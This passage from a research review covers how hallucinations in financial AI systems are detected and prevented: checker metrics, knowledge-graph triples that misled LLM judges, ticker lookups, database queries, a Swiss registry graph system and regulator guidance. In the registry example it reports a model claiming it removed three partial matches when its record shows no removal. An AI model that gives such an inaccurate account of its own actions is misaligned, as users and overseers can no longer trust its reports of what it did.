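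$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A checker that calls every answer grounded never flags anything, so it is useless. But its recall is 1 and its precision is 513/755, or 0.679, which gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.679 \times 1}{0.679 + 1} \approx 0.809$$

The MCC exposes such a checker because it uses all four possible outcomes:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

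Here *TP* is the number of grounded answers passed, *TN* the hallucinated answers flagged, *FP* the hallucinated answers passed and *FN* the grounded answers flagged. A perfect checker scores 1, and one no better than guessing scores about 0. For a checker that passes everything, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which by convention counts as 0.

### What the triples did

| Checker | How it works | F1, text only | F1, with triples | MCC, text only | MCC, with triples |
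|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Language model rates the answer from 1 to 5 | 0.863 | 0.818 | 0.505 | 0.205 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Same | 0.849 | 0.806 | 0.493 | 0.159 |
| Lynx-8B | Language model trained to detect hallucinations | 0.831 | 0.809 | 0.374 | 0.185 |
| Vectara | Classifier trained to score factual consistency | 0.848 | 0.810 | 0.435 | 0.242 |
| LettuceDetect | Marks unsupported stretches of the answer | 0.827 | 0.809 | 0.343 | 0.054 |
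| DeBERTa-v3 | Tests whether the text contradicts the answer | 0.809 | 0.808 | 0.177 | 0.117 |
| Qwen embeddings | Measures similarity between the answer and each line | 0.824 | 0.824 | 0.317 | 0.288 |
| Stella embeddings | Same | 0.820 | 0.809 | 0.304 | 0.264 |
| Calling every answer grounded | | 0.809 | 0.809 | 0 | 0 |

A checker that passes every answer gets an F1 of 0.809. With triples, only the Qwen judge and the Qwen embeddings clearly beat that, by at most 0.015, and the other six checkers scored between 0.806 and 0.810. The researchers also chose each checker's threshold, the score above which it passes an answer, by trying many values on the same 755 answers they used to evaluate it. A checker with no ability can nearly always reach 0.809 this way, because a low enough threshold passes everything.

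Adding triples changed the Qwen judge's verdict on 113 answers, correcting 20 and making 93 wrong. The paper doesn't report the judge's full counts, but they can be estimated from its scores. Without the triples, an F1 of 0.863 and an MCC of 0.505 are consistent with the judge catching 116 of the 242 hallucinated answers and wrongly flagging 28 grounded ones. With the triples, the F1 and the net loss of 73 correct verdicts imply that it caught only about 20 hallucinated answers and passed almost all the answers it checked.

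Kumar and colleagues' explanation is that the judges favored the triples over the text, even when the two conflicted. The most common fault they found in the triples was a wrong date or period. If a triple labels the 2023 figure as 2024 and the answer repeats the error, the judge passes the answer because it matches the triple.

The Qwen embeddings' verdicts were much more stable, with 22 corrected and 31 made wrong. The embedding score depends on the line of text most similar to the answer, so a few extra lines rarely change it. But similarity is a crude test of accuracy that can easily miss a wrong year. The language-model judges performed best in the test when given only the text. This suggests that a graph-based system should check answers against the source passages, without the triples.

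*KG-Guard* (2026) also found that giving language-model judges more material, such as the retrieved part of the graph, did not consistently help them detect hallucinations. On one set of general questions, GPT-5-mini as judge scored 59.2 out of 100 on F1, while a detector built to use the graph's structure scored 82.0. So triples may still help a checker designed to use them.

### Weaknesses in the test

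Some of the labels are doubtful. One person labelled each answer, so the study could not measure how often two people would have agreed. The labellers were AI researchers and engineers at the company that ran the study, with some experience of finance.

The labelling rule also counts an answer as hallucinated if its supporting triple contains wrong values, even if the answer matches the text. A checker that reads only the text would pass such an answer and be marked wrong. The paper doesn't report how many labels depended on this rule. Answers that left out a unit such as "million" also counted as hallucinated, which is stricter than most definitions but sensible for finance.

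Nobody checked the triples by hand, and the researchers applied their automatic checks loosely to keep realistic errors. A cleaner graph might do less damage, but because nobody counted the wrong triples, the test can't show how clean a graph must be before adding its triples helps.

The researchers kept only pages on which an automatic filter had rejected at least one question or answer, so the 32% doesn't represent the hallucination rate in ordinary use, which might be lower. If it is lower, calling everything grounded would get an even higher F1.

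Qwen3-235B wrote, filtered and judged the answers, so it may have judged its own work too leniently. But GPT-OSS-120B didn't write any of the answers, and its MCC fell even more when the triples were added, so leniency doesn't explain the main result.

### Errors that checkers miss

A single score also doesn't show which kinds of error a checker misses. For *Beyond Binary Detection*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) generated nine kinds of false answers about company filings and ran a language-model checker on them. It missed 6.8% of wrong numbers and 11.1% of wrong dates or periods, but 26.4% of unsupported inferences and 38.2% of reasoning errors. Unsupported explanations of a company's results, which matter a great deal to investors, are probably closer to the kinds it missed most.

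The checker's overall accuracy was 80.2%. Of the 4,085 usable answers, 3,654 were hallucinated, so flagging every answer would have been 89% accurate. Chen and colleagues' improved checker reached 95.6%, but its instructions let it compare each answer with the correct one, which isn't available when an investor asks a new question.

They also found a flaw in PHANTOM, the set of questions about filings that they based their test on. Its hallucinated answers average 77 words and its correct ones 35, so a checker could do well on PHANTOM just by flagging long answers as hallucinated.

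The graph-reasoning study has a similar problem. Its detector, LUCID, tracks which triples the model attended to while writing and combines this with the shape of the graph. It beat 15 other methods on the researchers' combined score, with an average accuracy of about 73%. But about 70% of the answers had no hallucination, so labeling every answer hallucination-free would have been nearly as accurate. LUCID is still useful for ranking answers by risk. When the researchers sent only the answers it rated risky to the larger Qwen model, accuracy was almost as high as when that model answered every question, at 55% lower cost.

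Another approach is to check one claim at a time. *FinGround* (2026) sorts claims into six types, each with its own test. For a claim about a regulation, for example, it looks up the rule in a database. This at least lets a system check numbers differently from inferences.

Some checkers work without a source to compare against. They ask the model the same question several times and treat answers that differ in meaning as a warning. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested this at the bank BNY with ten answers per question. On summaries of invented financial texts with easily confused names, the standard method gave no warning for 99% of the questions that produced a hallucination, because it grouped all ten answers as having the same meaning.

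The standard method may have done poorly partly because it grouped answers whose embeddings were similar enough, and two summaries of the same text can have very similar embeddings even if their figures differ. A version that measured the degree of similarity did better with GPT-5.4. Given one hallucinated and one sound summary, it rated the hallucinated one riskier about 75% of the time, compared with about 49% for the standard method. Consistent answers can still be wrong, such as when a model gives the same incorrect stock code ten times.

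### Where experts and an automatic scorer disagreed

Automatic scores can get the direction of a result wrong. *Evidence-Supported Credit Risk Report Generation Using News-Centric Financial Knowledge Graph* (Jiménez-Villén, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces FinKG-News, a graph that links companies to 354 world events through news articles. A language model used the graph, company accounts and records of share dealing by insiders to write reports on how likely five companies were to have trouble repaying their debts. Financial experts and an automatic scorer rated the reports from 0 to 1.

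The experts preferred the graph-based reports for all five companies, by 0.185 to 0.340. The automatic scores showed smaller gains for four companies and none for the fifth. The paper gives detailed scores only for the prison operator CoreCivic, which had the largest gain in the experts' ratings.

| CoreCivic report, score for avoiding fabrication | Without the added data | With the graph and other data |
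|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Automatic scorer | 0.80 | 0.45 |

A team that relied on the automatic scorer would have concluded that the graph led to more invented content. One possible reason is that the graph-based report contains more specific claims, which the scorer may flag as invented when it can't look them up.

The experts' scores don't show that the graph itself reduced fabrication. The model that wrote the baseline reports received only the task and a description of what to cover, and no company data. Giving it the accounts and insider records without the graph might have produced much of the improvement. The paper also doesn't state how many experts took part or whether they knew which system had written each report.

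Some of the evidence in the graph is weak too. FinKG-News records that an event "impacts" a company whenever a news article mentions both, so an article about a war that also mentions CoreCivic would link the two. Jiménez-Villén and colleagues suggest a causality check as future work.

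## Would a lookup table, a database query or a human check do as well?

A lookup table would probably do as well for stock codes. Exchanges and data firms publish lists that pair each company with its code, and a program can search one without a graph. FinKario's ticker edge holds the same pair, but a language model extracted it from a broker's report. The case for building a graph therefore has to depend on facts that these lists don't contain.

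### Checking a ticker against a list

Dolphin, Blankenship and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Structured Insights from Financial News*, describe how the market data company Polygon.io tags news articles with tickers. A language model reads an article and names the companies in it, with a ticker for each. It can copy the names from the text, but articles often leave out the ticker, so the model has to recall it. The system then checks each ticker:

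1. A program looks up the ticker in a reference list and gets the official name of whatever trades under it.
2. The model compares that name with the company in the article.
3. If they don't match, a program searches more than 42,000 pairs of names and tickers for the most similar name.
4. The model compares the names again. If they still don't match, the program drops the company.

In the paper's example, an article recommends the drug companies AbbVie and Pfizer. The model gave the right ticker for AbbVie but wrote PFI for Pfizer. The list showed that PFI belonged to the Invesco Dorsey Wright Financial Momentum ETF, a fund whose units trade like shares. The model rejected the match, the search found PFE, and the model accepted it. The same check would have caught the error about Haier Biomedical, because looking up 600193 would have returned a building contractor's name.

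The check works because comparing two names is much easier than recalling a code. It fails when a company's everyday name differs from its official one. For example, the search can't match "Google" to its parent company, Alphabet, so staff look for companies whose tickers are often missing and add the name pairs by hand.

Similar company names can also cause wrong matches. The search ranks candidates by the longest run of letters they share with the name in the article, then by the number of shared words, then by how few single-letter edits would make the names identical. Suppose an article about Dunmarrow Energy calls it only "Dunmarrow", and the model's first ticker was wrong. Dunmarrow Pumps and Dunmarrow Energy tie on letters and words, so the program picks Dunmarrow Pumps, which needs one fewer edit because "Pumps" is one letter shorter than "Energy". If the model is given only the two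 names, it will probably accept the match.

Dolphin and colleagues compared their system's tags with the publishers' tags on 5,530 articles from 2023. For 90% of the articles, the system found every ticker the publisher had listed, and for 22% it added others. Most of the additions were other securities of the same company, such as GOOGL alongside GOOG. The extra tickers suit a news search, but a purchase requires the right one, because GOOG and GOOGL are different classes of share. The paper reverses the two, describing GOOG as Alphabet's Class A shares and GOOGL as Class C.

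The test doesn't measure how many tickers were wrong or how many errors the check removed. It also left out funds, so a wrong code like PFI would not have shown up among the additions. Genuine misses were rare and came mostly from articles about many little-known companies. When the system fails on those articles, it tends to leave a blank, which is safer than a wrong code.

### Calling a data service

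A system can also fetch the facts from a data service before the model answers. The developer gives the model a list of functions, and the model writes the name of one and its input values. A program runs the function and returns the result.

Shen's essay, which contains no experiments, describes a client who wants to buy 300 Tesla shares at a limit of $399.99 if the price is below $400. Shen told Google's Gemini that it had one function for prices and another for orders, and asked it to plan the steps. Gemini chose the right functions in the right order, but it also looked up the price itself. Shen points out that a real system would have to use the price function. A data service therefore prevents invented figures only if the software ensures that the figures in the answer come from the service.

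Company accounts are available in the same way. The SEC runs a free service that returns the figures companies have tagged in their filings, with the period each figure covers, the filing it came from and the filing date. A program can use the filing dates to pick the latest version of a restated profit figure, or the version investors had on a past date.

These services need an identifier. A request for the price of PFI returns a real price for the wrong security, so the system has to match the company's name to the correct identifier first.

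Lookup tables and database queries also can't correct a misread request. In another of Shen's examples, a client asks for 234,000 Tesla shares and the agent buys $234,000 worth, which is about 709 shares at $330 each. The ticker and price are right. Shen suggests comparing the model's reading of a request with a conventional program's, and testing the system on past requests with known correct readings. For important work that isn't automated, a second person should also review the inputs and the answer.

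### Rankings from the Swiss commercial registry

A question such as "which companies have the most capital?" is hard for text retrieval, because usually no passage contains the ranking. A database can calculate it.

Capozzi and Helbing (2026), in *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis*, built a system that does this for the Swiss Official Gazette of Commerce, which publishes legal notices about company formations, bankruptcies and management changes. They turned about seven million records from 2018 to 2025 into a graph. A program loaded 935,014 companies from the gazette's structured fields. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, then extracted another 112,344 companies and 606,392 people from the text of the notices.

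GPT-4o mini first classifies each question. If the question calls for a ranking or a count, the program withholds the tools for exploring single companies and offers ready-made functions for ranking and counting, plus a restricted option for custom queries. In the paper's example, a user asks for the top ten crypto companies in Zürich by capital. The model fills in the city, the keyword "crypto", the measure and the limit of ten. The database returns seven companies in order of capital, the first with 3.1 million francs.

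The model wrote the text around the order and the amounts, but didn't generate either of them. In that text, it said it had removed three partial matches. However, the answer seems to list all seven companies that the database returned, and the printed record shows no removal. The model apparently made up an explanation for why there were seven companies instead of ten.

The ranking's quality also depends on the filter. A company that describes its business as "digital assets" might not match the keyword "crypto", and the user would have no sign that it was missing.

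Capozzi and Helbing tested seven systems on 60 questions they had written and checked by hand. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 1 against the reference answer. On a sample of 40 judgments, its correctness scores correlated with human scores at 0.72.

| System | Correctness | Questions where it retrieved relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Text search by meaning | 0.14 | 28% |
| Text search by keyword | 0.24 | 30% |
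| Both text searches combined | 0.26 | 53% |
| Graph without the facts extracted by the model | 0.55 | 78% |
| Graph with no chance to retry a search | 0.55 | 58% |
| Graph without the step that classifies questions | 0.71 | 85% |
| Full graph system | 0.83 | 95% |

The graph system scored much higher than text search on correctness, but not on how well the evidence supported its answers. On a separate set of 300 questions, the full graph system scored 0.90 for evidence support and semantic search scored 0.91. Keyword search scored 0.98, mainly because it rarely gave a useful answer and so made few unsupported claims.

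### What the graph contributed

None of the seven systems ran queries on ordinary tables, so the test doesn't separate the benefit of a graph from the benefit of exact data. The Zürich ranking doesn't need a graph. A table with one row per company could answer it with a standard database query:

```
SELECT name, capital FROM companies
WHERE city = 'Zürich' AND purpose LIKE '%crypto%'
ORDER BY capital DESC LIMIT 10;
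```

The query follows no links between companies. Links matter more for questions about people. In the Swiss graph, people and companies connect through events, such as a bankruptcy notice. To find the other companies a liquidator has handled, the program goes from the person to their notices and then to the companies. An ordinary database could do this by joining three tables, although these queries get harder to write as the chains of links get longer.

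The questions about people also depend on the facts the model extracted. Without those facts, the score fell from 0.83 to 0.55. Tool errors may explain part of this drop, because the reduced system had a tool error rate of 45%, compared with about 1% for the full one.

Extraction also brought errors into the graph. In a manual check of 120 notices, 99% of the people the model extracted were correct. When the check also covered their roles, such as creditor or liquidator, only 70% of the extracted links were correct, and the model found 48% of the links in the notices. The capital figures don't have these extraction errors because they come straight from the registry.

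To protect the identifiers, the researchers' program replaced each record's long code with a small number before sending notices to the model, and restored the code afterwards. The model never had to copy the code, so it couldn't garble it. This would work just as well without a graph.

People are harder to identify because the gazette gives them no stable official number. The program puts the words of each name in alphabetical order, so "Doe, John" and "John Doe" both get the key "doejohn". The system uses these keys to collect a person's history, so it would probably mix the histories of two different people called John Doe. The researchers checked the name groups, and 96% of the comparisons passed, but they compared only spelling, which couldn't reveal this error.

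The system also made mistakes about companies. In one test conversation, it treated a company in liquidation as a separate firm connected to the original. It repeated the mistake in its next answer and so reported too many connected companies.

### Which remedy fits which error

The table shows whether each remedy would prevent or catch each kind of error. "Lookup" means a list of names and codes, and a citation check compares each claim with the passage it cites. A dagger (†) marks a judgment based on reasoning rather than on an experiment that measured that error or a similar one.

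| Error | Lookup | Database query | Text retrieval | Graph retrieval | Citation check | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong code | Yes† | Yes† | Partly | Yes† | Partly† | Yes† |
| Wrong number | No† | Yes† | Partly† | Partly† | Yes | Yes† |
| Wrong period | No† | Yes† | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes† |
| Invented event | No† | Partly† | Partly† | Partly† | Yes† | Yes† |
| Unsupported cause | No† | No† | Partly† | Partly† | Partly | Partly† |
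| Unsupported forecast | No† | No† | No† | No† | Partly† | Partly† |

Only six of the 36 judgments rest on experiments, and those experiments are indirect evidence. For text retrieval, passages from Wikipedia helped old models match tickers to companies, and searching by exact words usually found the right year. GraphRAG did better than text retrieval on questions about changes between years. In the closest test of citation checks, a checker missed few wrong numbers and dates but missed about a quarter of unsupported inferences. It judged whole answers, so checking claim by claim might do better.

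A database query would do as well only if the program has the right company and the query fixes the period as a condition. Human review works only if the reviewer opens the source. Founder Securities published its report on a meeting that never took place, even though people normally handle a broker's research before publication. A reader who only checked whether the paragraph sounded right would have approved it.

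Forecasts are the hardest to fix because no source can confirm them in advance. At best, the answer can name the broker who made the forecast. If the model makes its own forecast, a reviewer can check the figures behind it and judge the reasoning, but can't look up whether the forecast is correct.

### What supervisors ask of firms

FINRA's *GenAI*, a section of the US broker regulator's 2026 oversight report, states that its existing rules apply to AI as they do to any other tool. Firms must already have a supervisory system suited to their business. The section also lists measures for firms to consider:

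- testing a model's accuracy and reliability
- storing prompts and answers
- recording which version of the model was in use
- having people review its output and check regularly for errors

FINRA found that the most common use of generative AI among its member firms was summarising documents and extracting information from them. Checking each claim in a summary may not be enough, because the summary can still mislead by leaving out a caveat.

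*FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that 25% of member firms have told the regulator they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA's 2027 report, published on 7 December 2026, warns that AI agents can compound hallucinated errors. Its suggested safeguards include keeping agents away from trading, payment and account-modification systems, logging what they do, and making clear who can shut them down. An agent that can't place orders can still give an analyst the wrong stock code, but a person then has a chance to notice before any money moves.

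In October 2026, the Securities Association of China, the brokers' self-regulatory body, sent brokers a report that addressed AI in research. According to *中证协报告：禁止分析师直接采信AI生成的未经核验内容* (2026), an item from the newspaper 证券时报 (Securities Times), the association found that brokers generally hadn't defined where analysts may use AI, and that some analysts had used false AI-generated content in public without checking it. The association recommends internal controls that check whether AI output is true, logical and compliant, and bars analysts from directly adopting unverified data, opinions, market projections or conclusions from AI.

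It is unclear how binding the ban is, because it appears in a statistical report on brokers' research business in 2025. A commentary in the same newspaper, *AI是助手不是替身 研报责任主体仍是分析师* (2026), treats the ban as an industry standard and holds the analyst responsible for the published report. It also describes research reports with misdated policies and untraceable data, the kind of error Founder Securities made.

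The American and Chinese texts both address checking and responsibility, not how a system retrieves its facts. A firm could meet these expectations with a graph, a database or a list of codes, as long as someone can trace and check the output.

### When a graph is worth building

The best reason to build a graph is to store relations that no ready-made table holds. Suppose Dunmarrow Pumps buys castings from a foundry, and the foundry's main site is on strike. The first fact is in Dunmarrow's annual report and the second is in a local newspaper. A graph can link them, so that a query finds the listed companies the strike might affect. A stock list or a service that returns tagged accounting figures can't do this.

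The path through the graph is also easy to inspect. If each link points to its source passage, an analyst can check whether Dunmarrow buys from that foundry and whether the strike has ended. But other systems can be just as easy to inspect. Capozzi and Helbing's dashboard shows each function the model called, the values it used and the records that came back, and a program could do the same for queries on ordinary tables. Capozzi and Helbing haven't tested whether their display helps people find errors.

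Building a graph from text is expensive. To limit costs, Capozzi and Helbing ran the extraction on only 541,345 of their 2.2 million events, about a quarter, and gave the model at most 2,000 characters of each. The model therefore couldn't extract people or links mentioned only later in a long notice, although the system could still search the notice's text. A financial graph must also be updated constantly, because facts such as suppliers and merger plans change.

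Most of the new errors come from having a model extract facts from text, not from storing them as a graph. A graph filled directly from an exchange's list would hold the same codes as the list. It would make sense to load codes, accounts and share prices from official data and use a model only for relations found only in text. Nobody seems to have tested how much such a graph adds by giving the same model the same official data in tables and comparing the answers.
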